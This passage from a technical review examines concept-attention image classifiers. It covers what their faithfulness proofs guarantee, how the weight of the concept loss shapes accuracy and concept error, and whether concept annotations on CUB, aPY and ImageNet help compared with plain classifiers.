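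### Several heads, and concepts that change with the image

Rigotti and colleagues state the equation for one attention head "for simplicity" but use several in their experiments. Each head has its own β's, and the class score is a sum over heads as well as concepts. Their code returns the attention map averaged over heads, which no longer determines the prediction. Suppose concept a contributes 3 to a class in one head and −3 in another, while concept b contributes nothing in either. If the first head attends only to a and the second only to b, the score is 3. If they swap, it is −3. The averaged attention is ½ on each concept in both cases. An exact explanation would have to list the attention and contributions for each head.

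Hong and colleagues cite Proposition 1 to claim that their model is faithful by design. Since they compute the concept vectors from each input, the values change too, and β_c becomes β_c(x). The proof of the first part still works for any single image, because it doesn't involve comparing images. But "black wing" can now favour one species in one photograph and a different species in the next, so a reader has to work out what each concept contributes separately for each image. For this case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a penalty on coefficients that change too quickly, but Hong and colleagues' training loss has no such term.

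### What the head receives

The proof makes no assumptions about labels or training, so the first part of Proposition 1 holds at λ = 0 and even for a network with random weights. It guarantees that column 17 of the attention map affects the class scores in a known way. Whether column 17 has anything to do with black wings depends on the network that produces the patch vectors, which the proof doesn't cover.

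Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a readable final layer does not guarantee meaningful concepts. They study models that project the internal features of a frozen, pretrained network onto concept scores and classify from those scores. These models can reach competitive accuracy even with random projections, whose "concepts" mean nothing. This is partly because, if the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m or more random scores almost always determine them exactly. The final classifier can then recover the original features from the scores and apply the original classifier to them.

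Attention weights aren't linear scores, so the construction doesn't carry over unchanged, but something close to it does. When a patch's attention scores s_c are all small, the exponential of s_c is roughly 1 + s_c, and

$$a_c\approx\frac{1+s_c-\bar s}{C},$$

where s̄ is the average score. Attention is then nearly uniform, and its small deviations from uniform are linear in the patch vector. Large β's can amplify the deviations back to any size. With 64 concepts and long enough query vectors, the head for aPY could imitate any linear classifier over the 32 classes as closely as one likes. Every column would still have an exact contribution to every class, and none of the columns would need a meaning that a person could name.

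*FaCT* (2025) makes the same distinction for a model with broader guarantees. By design, the model's concepts can be traced back to the input as well as forward to the class scores. According to the paper, however, such a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee interpretable concepts.

### Patches that carry information from elsewhere

For spatial concepts, there is a second gap between the guarantee and the way people read the map. The head's input for patch 51 is a vector that has already passed through the transformer's layers, rather than the patch's pixels. Each layer adds to every patch's vector a weighted average of information from all the others. The vector at patch 51 can therefore contain information about the tail after just one layer, and a large vision transformer has 24. A heat map that links "yellow forehead" to patch 51 suggests that the network found a yellow forehead there,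 but does not prove it.

The attention weight a_pc is a function of the whole image. A network could recognise the species from its tail, pass that information to the forehead's position, and produce attention that matches the label even if the forehead is hidden. The additive equation would still hold exactly, but it sums contributions from concepts, not from separate regions of the image.

Transformers aren't additive over their inputs in general. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that no single-layer transformer can reproduce a sum of separate token contributions for every text up to a given length, if any token after the first position contributes anything. The proof compares texts that repeat one word. If we ignore position information, attention averages identical vectors, so the output stays the same as the text gets longer, whereas a sum would change.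 Images have a fixed number of patches, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

There is good evidence that trained vision transformers move information between patches in a way that undermines the natural reading of a heat map. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined patches whose output vectors are unusually long. A classifier given just one of these vectors identified the image's class much more accurately than one given an ordinary patch vector, so these patches hold information about the whole image. The paper hypothesized that large networks reuse redundant patches as storage and discard what was visible there. It proposed adding empty input elements, called registers, for the network to use as storage instead.

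Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed that in the largest DINOv2 model the long vectors sit mostly on patches that resemble their neighbours. They also found long vectors in smaller networks, which the original account had not predicted, but found none in two of the models. In another model, some patches drew excessive attention without long vectors. The problem is therefore widespread but not universal, and vector length doesn't reliably detect it.

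Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured displaced information more directly. For each image, they found the patch whose vector was most similar to the network's summary of the whole image, and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network (ResNet). Accuracy didn't fall when they masked more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar ones. The vectors of those patches resembled the summary, but their pixels were mostly background that the network didn't need.

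Limiting each patch's view to a small window in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the share inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Some mixing between patches is therefore useful. Concept attention needs it too, because a yellow patch seen alone could be a forehead, a belly or a flower.

None of these networks was a Concept Transformer, and similarity to a summary vector isn't the same as attention to a concept. Shi and colleagues also attribute the displacement partly to training with only whole-image labels. Spatial concept labels supply some of the missing detail, so concept supervision might reduce the problem. On CUB, though, it can directly constrain only the few patches with a marked body part. The other 181 or more patches supply at least 92% of the attention that the head averages into γ. If the loss omits their rows, a background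 patch that stores information about the bird can send it to the classifier through any concept.

### What a small concept loss implies

The concept loss adds one modest guarantee to those of the architecture. Let ε be the squared error ‖A − H‖²_F on one image, with every row included. Let z_i(H) be the score that class i would get if the target map replaced the attention map. Then

$$|z_i(A)-z_i(H)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{P}}\;\sqrt{\sum_c(\beta_c)_i^2}.$$

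This follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality first to the average over patches and then to the sum over concepts. When ε is small enough, the classifier behaves almost as if it had received the human labels.

How small ε must be depends on the β's, which the concept loss doesn't limit. For a global head, P is 1, and an error of 0.06, about the lowest that Rigotti and colleagues report for aPY, has a square root of about 0.24. If the second factor is 20, the class score can differ by almost 5 from the score that the labels would give, which is enough to change many predictions. Small departures from the target can therefore carry information about the class that the labels don't contain, which researchers call leakage. Dropping unlabelled rows from the loss weakens the guarantee further, because ε then doesn't measure the error on those patches. The bound also applies only to images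 for which someone has measured ε, and a low concept loss in training doesn't prove that the loss will be low on a new photograph.

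## Experiments that vary the weight of the concept loss

The coefficient λ determines how much extra task loss is acceptable in exchange for attention closer to the labels. Rigotti and colleagues, using aPY, and Hong and colleagues, using CUB, each retrained the same kind of model with several values of λ. Part of the outcome follows from the form of the loss alone.

### What must happen at an exact minimum

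Let T be the task loss on the training images and E the concept loss on the same images. Suppose one network minimises T + λ₁E exactly and has losses T₁ and E₁. Another minimises T + λ₂E, with λ₂ larger than λ₁, and has losses T₂ and E₂. Each network is the best possible for its own λ, so the other cannot score lower there:

$$T_1+\lambda_1E_1\le T_2+\lambda_1E_2,\qquad T_2+\lambda_2E_2\le T_1+\lambda_2E_1.$$

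Adding the inequalities cancels the T's and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)E₂ ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)E₁, so E₂ ≤ E₁. The left inequality then gives T₁ ≤ T₂. A larger λ therefore never raises the concept loss or lowers the task loss. The proof holds for any architecture and any shape of either loss.

When the two concept losses differ, the same inequalities also limit the price of a better fit to the labels:

$$\lambda_1\le\frac{T_2-T_1}{E_1-E_2}\le\lambda_2.$$

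The fraction is the increase in task loss per unit decrease in concept loss. When λ rises from 1 to 2, for example, the fraction must lie between 1 and 2.

A model with a single attention weight a makes this concrete. Let the task loss be (a − t)² with t = 0.2, and the concept loss (a − h)² with h = 0.8, so that (t − h)² = 0.36. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

$$a=\frac{t+\lambda h}{1+\lambda},\qquad T=\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2(t-h)^2,\qquad E=\frac{(t-h)^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

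| λ | Attention a | Task loss in training | Concept loss | Task loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The last column adds the assumption that 0.2 is the best attention weight only for the training images, and that 0.5 would be best for new ones. This could happen if most training photographs of a species showed it on water. The network could then recognise the species from the water and put little attention on the wing, which would work less well on photographs taken elsewhere. Training with the labels moves attention back towards the wing. The task loss on new images falls until λ = 1 and then rises, while the task loss in training rises throughout. The proof therefore doesn't rule out better accuracy on new images. The labels can also act as a regulariser,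 which keeps a network from relying on chance patterns in its training data.

The task loss can also rise without changing accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct class gets the highest probability. If a network's probability for the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on every image, its log loss rises but its accuracy stays the same.

Real training stops after a set number of epochs (passes through the training images) rather than at an exact minimum, and runs with different λ can end up in different local minima, so we should expect small reversals in a sweep. The losses can also change abruptly as λ increases. Suppose training could produce only three networks, with task and concept losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). The total loss is lowest for (0, 1) when λ is below 1 and for (1, 0) when λ is above 1. No λ makes (0.6, 0.6) the minimum, although it may be the compromise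 a researcher wants. A sudden drop in accuracy as λ increases therefore doesn't rule out a milder compromise.

### The sweep on aPY

Rigotti and colleagues trained on aPY for 500 epochs with five values of λ. Their image network was a Compact Convolutional Transformer, a small transformer that received its input from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. They report accuracy on aPY and on aPascal, the larger of the two collections that make up aPY.

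| λ | Concept error | Classification log loss | Accuracy, aPascal (%) | Accuracy, aPY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2463 | 0.1475 | 84.7 | 61.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1152 | 0.1526 | 85.1 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 0.0855 | 0.1530 | 85.6 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 0.0737 | 0.1596 | 85.8 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 0.0596 | 0.1734 | 85.4 | 61.2 |

Both losses move in the predicted direction at every step. The concept error falls by a factor of about four, although Rigotti and colleagues describe the fall as approximately one order of magnitude. About 70% of this fall happens between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5. The log loss rises by 18%, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct class drops from 86% to 84%.

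Accuracy varies by only 1.4 points on aPY and 1.1 on aPascal, with no clear trend. Rigotti and colleagues conclude that the concept loss doesn't seem to affect accuracy significantly. They repeated the experiments with six data seeds but give no measure of spread. *ASCENT-ViT* reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three seeds on this dataset, with a different image network. So differences of about a point could easily be noise, including the apparent gain on aPascal at λ = 2.

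The concept loss thus worsens the log loss but not accuracy. However, the log loss reported at λ = 0, 0.1475, can't be the ordinary average over the aPY test set. When a classifier gets an image wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has at most ½ and the log loss on that image is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At λ = 0 the network gets 38.8% of the aPY test images wrong, so its average log loss on them all would be at least 0.388 × 0.69 ≈ 0.27. The reported value is possible on the aPascal test set, but only if most of the mistakes were near ties. The losses may instead come from the training images, in which case the table doesn't show whether probabilities on new images got worse, or whether attention on new images matched the labels better.

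Even if these numbers are training losses, they can't all come from exact minima. The network trained with λ = 0.5 has a total loss of 0.1526 + 0.5 × 0.1152 ≈ 0.210. On the same objective, the networks trained with λ = 1 and λ = 5 would have totals of 0.196 and 0.203. An exact minimum at λ = 0.5 could be no higher than either.

A different scale for the concept loss during training can't explain this. To keep the rise in task loss per unit drop in concept loss within its limits, the training code would have to multiply the reported error by at least 0.078 for the step from λ = 0 to 0.5 and by at most 0.027 for the step from 0.5 to 1, and no single factor does both. If the losses do come from training images, then training at λ = 0.5 stopped well short of the minimum, and the model could have fit the labels more closely with almost no increase in task loss.

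The aPascal and aPY accuracy columns may also be less independent than they look. aPY adds 2,644 objects from a Yahoo image search to aPascal. Researchers typically use these only for testing, and their classes, such as monkey, don't occur in aPascal. Before Rigotti and colleagues removed the objects without attributes, aPascal's 6,355 test objects made up 71% of the two test collections combined. Getting 85% of those right and almost none of the Yahoo objects would give an accuracy of about 60%, close to the reported aPY accuracy. The networks may have got almost all the Yahoo objects wrong because they never saw those classes in training. The aPY accuracy would then mostly be the aPascal accuracy scaled down.

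### Reading the concept errors

The size of the concept errors suggests that they are squared differences from rescaled targets, summed over concepts. *ASCENT-ViT* reports errors of 0.083 to 0.091 on the same dataset at λ = 1, close to Rigotti and colleagues' 0.0855, so the two papers probably use the same convention.

On this reading, uniform attention would score 0.034 if every object had the average 20 attributes. Its actual score is higher because the number of attributes varies and objects with few attributes have much larger errors. For example, if a third of the objects had 8 attributes, a third had 18 and a third had 34, the average would still be 20, but uniform attention would score 0.054, which is better than every network in the table.

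One can separate the part of the error that depends on choosing the right concepts. If m is the share of attention that falls on an object's k labelled concepts, then

$$\sum_c(a_c-h_c)^2=\sum_c a_c^2-\frac{2m-1}{k}.$$

The sum on the right depends only on how concentrated the attention is. The labels enter through m. For an object with 20 attributes, moving all the attention from wrong concepts to right ones lowers the error by just 0.1. The reported error falls by 0.187 between λ = 0 and λ = 5, so for such an object at least 0.087 of a fall that size would have to come from attention spreading out. (For objects with few attributes, choosing the right concepts matters more.)

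Very different maps can also produce an error near 0.06. For an object with 20 attributes, attention spread evenly over 9 labelled concepts gives 0.061. Attention spread evenly over 24 concepts, only 8 of them labelled, gives 0.058. Choosing 24 concepts at random would include between 7 and 8 labelled ones on average, so the second map is almost unrelated to the labels, yet its error is slightly lower.

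The fall in concept error alone therefore doesn't show that the networks learned the concepts. Rigotti and colleagues' example images suggest that the networks learned something, since the strongest concepts for one photograph of a dog include "snout", "eye" and "furry". But a handful of examples can't show how often this happens. Reporting m for each λ would be more informative than the squared error, and so would a comparison with a constant map that gives each concept its average target value. That map has the lowest squared error of any map that ignores the image, so it is a stricter baseline than uniform attention.

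### The sweep on CUB

Hong and colleagues varied λ for their Concept-Centric Transformer on CUB and found that the model performed best somewhere between λ = 0 and λ = 10. Performance got progressively worse above 10 and degraded severely at the highest values they tried. They don't report concept error for this sweep, so it is unclear whether the higher values of λ reduced it.

In the last column of the single-weight example, results are best at a middle weight and then decline. This pattern would mean that moderate supervision regularises the network and stronger supervision forces it to follow incomplete or wrong labels. But the range from 0 to 10 includes 0, so the result doesn't establish that any supervision helped. In a related experiment, Hong and colleagues varied both the learning rate and λ and found the best performance at a learning rate of 0.0001, especially with λ = 0. At learning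 rates of 0.1 and 1, accuracy was extremely low.

The severe drops in accuracy at high λ may have more to do with training than with the concept labels. As λ grows without limit, an exact minimiser has the lowest task loss among the models that fit the concept labels as closely as possible. The concept loss sends no direct gradient to the matrices that turn attended concepts into class scores, so the task loss can still train them. A classifier given only which of the 108 concepts are present should still be able to tell many bird species apart. A near-total loss of accuracy would therefore suggest that training failed to find such a classifier.

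A plausible explanation is that both losses send gradients into the image network, and AdamW rescales only their sum. If the unweighted gradients are equally large, the task loss contributes only about 1% of the combined gradient in those layers at λ = 100. The network then learns features mainly to reproduce the concept labels, and may never learn the ones that separate species with similar labels. Hong and colleagues trained on CUB for 50 epochs, which may be too few to learn those features from the weaker task gradient. Training longer at high λ, or starting from a network that already classifies well, would help distinguish slow training from a real conflict between the labels and the task.

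The entropy penalty on attention complicates the sweep further. If its weight stayed fixed, raising λ from 1 to 10 also made the concept loss ten times stronger relative to the entropy penalty. The proof above still applies if T stands for the task loss plus the weighted entropy penalty, but then it doesn't show how the task loss alone changes. A larger λ could spread attention over more concepts, which could lower the task loss while raising the entropy.

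The two sweeps together don't establish that λ is safe up to about 5 and harmful above 10, because they use different datasets, models and additional penalties, and their code may sum or average the concept loss differently. On aPY, accuracy had not clearly fallen and the concept error was still falling at λ = 5, the largest value tested. The aPY sweep therefore doesn't reach the point where supervision starts to reduce accuracy, if there is one.

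### How researchers choose λ

Most published values of λ are round numbers near 1. Rigotti and colleagues used λ = 2 for MNIST even/odd. Hong and colleagues used λ = 1 on CUB and on a version of CIFAR100, an image dataset whose 100 classes form 20 groups. *ASCENT-ViT* calls λ tunable but sets it to 1.0. It instead tunes a coefficient that controls how strongly features from several image scales enter the patch vectors, and uses different values on different datasets. On aPY, raising that coefficient from 0.1 to 10 lowered the concept error from 0.091 to 0.083. In Rigotti and colleagues' sweep, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered the concept error from 0.0855 to 0.0596.

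Researchers usually choose the weight by trying several values and comparing the results on validation images, which are in neither the training set nor the test set. Hong and colleagues set aside 1,000 CUB images for tuning. Their training set still has 5,994 images, the size of CUB's standard training set, so the validation images appear to come from the standard test set, leaving 4,794 for the final test. If so, their test accuracies are not measured on exactly the same images as results that use the full test set.

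Validation accuracy alone is a poor way to choose λ when accuracy barely depends on it. In the aPY table, accuracy is 0.2 points higher at λ = 2 than at λ = 1, well within the noise, while the concept error is lowest at λ = 5. A researcher who wants readable attention could take the largest λ whose validation log loss is within noise of the best one. This requires several seeds to estimate the noise, and concept labels on the validation images to check that the larger λ improves the match between attention and annotations.

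A value of λ that works in one paper may not work in another, even when both sum the loss in the same way. At the start of training, a classifier that gives all classes equal probability has a log loss of ln 200 ≈ 5.3 on CUB and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on MNIST even/odd, whereas the squared error for a row with one label is at most 2 on both. Datasets also differ in how much the concept labels conflict with the task. In the single-weight example, if t equals h, λ has no effect on the final result. MNIST even/odd is close to this case, because knowing the digit is enough to tell whether it is even or odd.

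Even within one paper, architectures trained with the same λ can differ in concept accuracy. On CIFAR100, Hong and colleagues used the 20 groups, such as "people", as the task and the 100 classes, such as "baby" and "boy", as concepts. They trained the Concept Transformer and their own model with the same image network, learning rate and λ = 1. The concept with the most attention was correct for 73.3% of test images with the Concept Transformer and 83.4% with their model. Accuracy on the 20 groups was much closer, at 92.1% and 93.0%.

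### Setting λ during training

Gradient descent can't learn λ the way it learns the network's other parameters. The derivative of T + λE with respect to λ is E, which is never negative, so gradient descent would push λ down to zero. Adding −log λ to the loss prevents this and makes the best λ equal to 1/E, but at that λ the loss becomes T + log E plus a constant. In the single-weight example, log E falls without limit as a approaches the label, so training would match the label regardless of the task loss.

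Another idea is to keep resetting λ so that the two losses contribute gradients of equal size. This removes the dependence on scale, but it doesn't determine a sensible compromise. In the example, the two gradients point in opposite directions for any a between 0.2 and 0.8, so making them equal in size cancels them exactly, and training would stop at the current value of a. With many parameters and noisy gradients the cancellation is less complete, but the rule still doesn't steer training toward a good fit to the labels over a poor one.

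Deshpande and Narasimhan reduce the weight linearly to zero, so they do not need to choose a final λ. This schedule suits their aim of faster training. For concept supervision, however, the final objective is the task loss alone, so nothing keeps attention on the labelled concepts during the last steps.

A more promising approach is to choose a ceiling ε for the concept loss instead of choosing λ. Training then minimises the task loss subject to E ≤ ε and adjusts λ as it goes:

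$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(E-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. While the concept loss is above the ceiling, λ grows, and once the loss is below the ceiling, λ shrinks. In the example, a ceiling of 0.09 leads to λ = 1. If another researcher averages the loss over 18,620 cells instead of summing it, the same ceiling is 18,620 times smaller, and λ grows to compensate. A ceiling is therefore easier to carry over between papers than λ, as long as both state how they measure the error.

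The ceiling has to be achievable, or λ would grow forever. With raw yes-or-no labels, a patch with several labels always leaves some error, so the ceiling can't be below that amount. The update can also fail when the compromise doesn't minimize the combined loss for any λ. In the example with three networks, a ceiling of 0.7 should select the one with losses (0.6, 0.6), but λ would rise and fall around 1 while training switched between (0, 1) and (1, 0). For aPY, a ceiling of 0.06 would be hard to interpret without knowing the concept loss of a map that ignores the image.

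## Training with and without concept annotations

Comparing a network trained at λ = 0 with one trained at a positive λ shows how concept labels affect accuracy, but the comparison can mislead if the concept head works badly without those labels. That probably happens on CUB, where researchers have reported the largest gain.

### Gains on digits and birds

In 2022, Rigotti and colleagues trained the Concept Transformer on MNIST even/odd with concept labels (λ = 2) and without them (λ = 0), using between 100 and 7,000 images. With 100 to 500 images, the labels raised test accuracy by about 5%. Both versions reached 99% with 7,000 images, so the labels no longer helped.

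The gain on CUB is larger, though the paper is inconsistent about its size. The results table gives 88.0% with concept labels and 76.9% without, a difference of 11.1 points. The text beside the table puts the gain at 8.2%, and the introduction puts it at 8–9%. Hong and colleagues retrained both versions for their 2024 paper and got 86.4% and 75.4%, a difference of 11.0 points, which supports the table's figure.

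The eleven-point gain nearly halves the number of mistakes on this dataset. But it only measures how much the concept labels help a Concept Transformer. Someone with an ordinary bird classifier would want to know whether a concept head trained with labels beats the head they already have.

### Comparing with a plain classifier

Answering that requires comparing three models with the same image network and training schedule but different heads: a plain head, an unsupervised concept head and a supervised concept head. Each published comparison covers two of the three.

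| Study and dataset | Plain head (%) | Concept head, no labels (%) | Concept head, labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigotti and colleagues, 2022, CUB | – | 76.9 | 88.0 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2024, CUB | – | 75.4 | 86.4 |
| *ASCENT-ViT*, 2025, CUB | 82.9 | – | 84.4 |
| *ASCENT-ViT*, 2025, Animals with Attributes 2 | 61.7 | – | 62.1 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2024, 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3 | 27.0 | – |

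The two rows from *ASCENT-ViT* each come from a single training run, with a ViT-Base image network and a supervised concept head modelled on the Concept Transformer. On CUB, the supervised head scored 1.5 points higher than the plain one, a difference of about 87 of the 5,794 images in the standard test set. In a separate comparison on aPY with a larger network, the plain head scored 81.3% and the supervised concept head 81.9%. The paper's main table gives 81.3 ± 0.8% for what appears to be the same concept head, so there may be no gain on aPY.

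If a plain head also trailed the supervised head by 1.5 points in Hong and colleagues' CUB experiment, it would score 84.9%. The unsupervised concept head would then be 9.5 points worse than the plain head, and most of the 11-point gain from supervision would only make up that deficit. This estimate is rough because it takes the 1.5-point gap from a different network.

The choice of image network can affect accuracy as much as the concept labels do. *ASCENT-ViT* reports CUB accuracies from 76.5% to 86.4% for the same kind of supervised head on different image networks. The lowest is close to the Concept Transformer's score without concept labels. A plain baseline from another paper that uses a different image network therefore can't replace the missing values in the table.

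The ImageNet result is the most direct evidence that the unsupervised head can do harm. Hong and colleagues tested the Concept Transformer on the first 200 ImageNet classes, which have no concept annotations, so it had to learn its 50 concepts without supervision. It scored 27.0%, while the same image network with a plain head scored 83.3%.

That gap probably overstates the harm. The Concept Transformer's learning rate was half the plain network's, because Hong and colleagues kept the value from their CUB experiments. They also trained for only 10 epochs, which at their batch sizes is about 10,000 updates, compared with about 19,000 on CUB. On aPY, where Rigotti and colleagues trained for 500 epochs, accuracy was about the same with and without labels. An unsupervised head that learns slowly would produce this pattern, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

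### Why the head may learn slowly without labels

The head's additive design may explain the slow learning. The head can tell two species apart only if average attention (the γ's) differs between their photographs and class contributions (the β's) differ between concepts.

Under the task loss, the two halves of the head, attention and the β's, can each learn only after the other has made some progress. If attention is exactly uniform for every image, all images get the same class scores. With equally many training images of each class, the gradients on the β's then cancel once the classes have equal probability, so the β's learn nothing that separates the classes. If instead all concepts have the same β's, moving attention from one concept to another changes no class score, so attention gets no gradient from the task loss.

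Random starting values break the tie only weakly, which slows early training. A simpler example is gradient descent on two numbers a and b to minimise (ab − 1)²/2. Starting from a = b = 0.01, it takes about six times as many small steps to bring ab to 0.63 as it does from a = 1 and b = 0.01. Concept labels act like the better starting point, because the concept loss directly pushes attention to differ between images while the β's are still uninformative.

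Training the unsupervised head on CUB for much longer would test this explanation. If it catches up with the plain head, the labels mainly saved training time. If it levels off near 76%, the head has a problem that longer training doesn't fix. The explanation also implies that targets with no visual meaning might help, as long as they differ consistently between species.

### Computing the concepts from the image

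Hong and colleagues' Concept-Centric Transformer largely avoids the loss. It computes its concept vectors from each image in a module based on *slot attention*, a method for grouping the parts of an image into a set of vectors called slots. There is one slot per concept, and the appendix to their paper gives the steps:

1. Each slot starts from an initial vector and produces a query. Each patch produces a key and a value.
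2. A softmax over the slots divides each patch among them, so the slots compete for patches.
3. The module rescales each slot's weights to sum to 1 over the patches and uses them to average the patch values.
4. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that decides how much of an old vector to keep, combines this average with the slot. Depending on the version, the module runs steps 2 to 4 once or three times.
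5. The module adds a learned position vector to each slot, and the slots then supply the keys and values for a concept head like the Concept Transformer's.

The model therefore has two attention maps. The concept loss applies only to the second map, which is between patches and finished slots. The first map has no labels for which patches should fill the "black wing" slot.

The best version scored 91.2 ± 0.2% on CUB with concept annotations and 90.9 ± 0.4% without them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from three seeds, and they overlap. The difference amounts to about 14 of the 4,794 test images that Hong and colleagues list. They kept the entropy penalty on attention in both cases, so the network trained without annotations still had some pressure towards concentrated attention.

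Without concept annotations, the same kind of head reached 83.7% accuracy on the 200 ImageNet classes with 50 concepts, slightly above the plain head's 83.3%. The Concept Transformer that scored 27.0% also had 50 concepts, so a shortage of concepts can't explain its low accuracy. With 800 or more classes, however, Hong and colleagues found that 50 concepts gave accuracy similar to or below the plain head's. With all 1,000 classes, 150 concepts put the model ahead of the plain head again.

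The results are probably better because the β's now depend on the image. Even if attention in the second map is uniform, the class scores are averages of vectors computed from the photograph, and these averages can still distinguish species. The task loss can therefore train the model to compute useful vectors from the start, even before the attention weights are informative. But accuracy may then depend little on those weights, so good accuracy without concept labels is weak evidence that the model has learned useful concepts.

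The benefit of labels thus seems to depend heavily on the architecture, but the models compared also use different image networks. The Concept-Centric Transformer's results with and without labels both come from Swin-Large, which computes attention within local windows. Rigotti and colleagues used an ordinary vision transformer on CUB, and Hong and colleagues followed their implementation when repeating the experiment. Some of the difference between gains of 11 and 0.3 points may therefore come from the image network rather than the concept head. Running the Concept-Centric Transformer without labels on the same vision transformer would separate the two effects.

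### Labels as extra class information

Concept labels could also raise accuracy without teaching the network to attend to the right evidence, because they may carry extra information about the classes.

The clearest case is MNIST even/odd. An even/odd label gives one bit of information, while a digit label gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits if the ten digits are equally common, so the concept-supervised network gets more than three times as much label information from each image. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary ten-digit classifier trained on the same images, with its answers converted to "even" or "odd", but Rigotti and colleagues don't report one. The 5% gain may therefore come more from the digit labels than from supervising attention.

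Hong and colleagues' CIFAR100 experiment has the same structure, with 100 fine classes as concepts for 20 groups. Their plain network, trained without the fine labels, assigned 86.2% of images to the right group, compared with 92.1% for the supervised Concept Transformer. Three methods without a concept head also used the fine labels, but on a different image network, and scored 1.1 to 2.2 points higher than that network's plain version. Fine labels can therefore help without concept attention, although these gains were smaller.

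The argument is less straightforward on CUB, because the task label is already the species. Attribute labels shared by a whole species add no information about an individual photograph beyond that label, but they do describe how species relate to one another. For 200 species and 108 attributes, they supply 21,600 yes-or-no values that the species names don't contain.

Attribute labels could help a lot when photographs are scarce. CUB has about 30 training images per species, but each attribute kept after filtering applies to at least 9 species. With labels shared across a species, a network would have at least about 270 positive examples of "black wing", and could reuse what it learned on a species with only 30 photographs. This is a legitimate benefit, but accuracy would also improve if the network treated "black wing" as the name of a group of species and recognised its members by their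 heads.

How far this applies to the Concept Transformer depends on the target maps. Rigotti and colleagues filter the attributes by species, but they don't make clear whether each photograph keeps its own labels or gets the species' common set. Even if each photograph keeps its own, the filter makes labels more alike within a species.

An easy baseline to add is an ordinary classifier with a second output layer that is trained to predict the 108 attribute labels and removed after training. If this network were as accurate as the supervised concept head, the labels would be useful for classification, but using them to supervise attention would not improve accuracy further.

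*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (June 2026) kept CUB's attribute labels throughout and varied only the annotation of where the body parts are. Its model has one attention query for each of 12 parts and predicts each attribute from the part it names. An extra loss pulls the centre of each part's attention towards the annotated point. Classification accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the fully supervised baseline, whether training used none of the annotated points or all of them.

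In the 2026 model, location labels improved where attention went but did little for task performance. If the same holds for the Concept Transformer, its gain on CUB comes from which attributes the labels list, not where they place them. The result may not carry over, because the 2026 model keeps its image network frozen, so location labels could change only the layers on top. In a Concept Transformer, they can also change the patch features. The 2026 model also uses a different attention loss and a learned estimate of where each part usually is, which may already supply some of the information in the location labels.

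### What shuffled labels would show

Researchers can test these explanations by damaging the target maps in a controlled way and training again. Neither Rigotti and colleagues nor *ASCENT-ViT* report such a control. Each kind of shuffling would remove different information:

| Change to the CUB targets | What the targets still convey | Meaning if the full gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Swap attribute sets between photographs of one species | Which attributes are typical of each species | Details of single photographs aren't needed |
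| Give each species another species' attribute sets | A consistent code for each species | The attributes' visual meaning isn't needed |
| Move each label to a random patch | Which attributes are present | Their locations aren't needed |
| Swap whole target maps among all photographs | Only the average target map | Any similar pull on attention is enough |

In the first two shuffles, each photograph should keep its own body-part points, so that only the attributes change and not their locations. If every photograph of a species already has the same labels, the first shuffle does nothing, which alone would show that the attribute labels were acting as information about the species.

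Giving each species the attributes of another is the most informative change for CUB. The targets would still differ consistently between species, so they could still help the head move away from uniform attention. But "black wing" would apply to an arbitrary mixture of birds, and species that look alike would no longer tend to share attributes. If accuracy still rose from 76% to 88%, the gain would have little to do with what the attributes describe. If it stayed near 76% or fell, the network would need attributes that are visible in the images, or at least shared by similar species.

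A control that shuffles the concept annotations has to break the connection between labels and images. Swapping the columns for "black wing" and "hooked bill" in every target map only renames them. Because the concept vectors start out random, the training problem is the same as before except for the random start, so accuracy should stay the same even if the network depends entirely on correct labels.

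## Whether attention matches the labelled concepts

We can check whether the "black wing" column of an attention map follows black wings by comparing attention with concept labels on images that the network didn't see in training. Task accuracy doesn't measure this directly. For spatial concepts, *ASCENT-ViT* has the most detailed comparison of this kind. It tests a concept head modelled on the Concept Transformer against a version that also receives image features at several scales.

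### A concept head with features at several scales

A fixed patch size suits some concepts better than others. A kidney cyst can be smaller than a patch, while an animal's body can cover dozens. The multi-scale head deals with this in four steps:

1. The vision transformer produces 196 patch vectors, as usual.
2. A small convolutional network processes the same image separately. It produces three grids of features, at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's width. These have 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells, or 1,029 in total. (The paper gives this total, but the sizes it prints for the three grids are 1,024, 196 and 16, which add up to 1,236.)
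3. Each patch vector gathers information from the grids by *deformable attention*. Instead of comparing the patch with all 1,029 cells, each attention head samples four points in each grid. It learns where to place them relative to the patch and how much weight to give each one.
4. The combined patch vectors enter a concept head with one attention map for spatial concepts and another for global ones.

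The third step combines the two kinds of information by

$$z=\mathrm{norm}(z_q+\psi\, I\, m),$$

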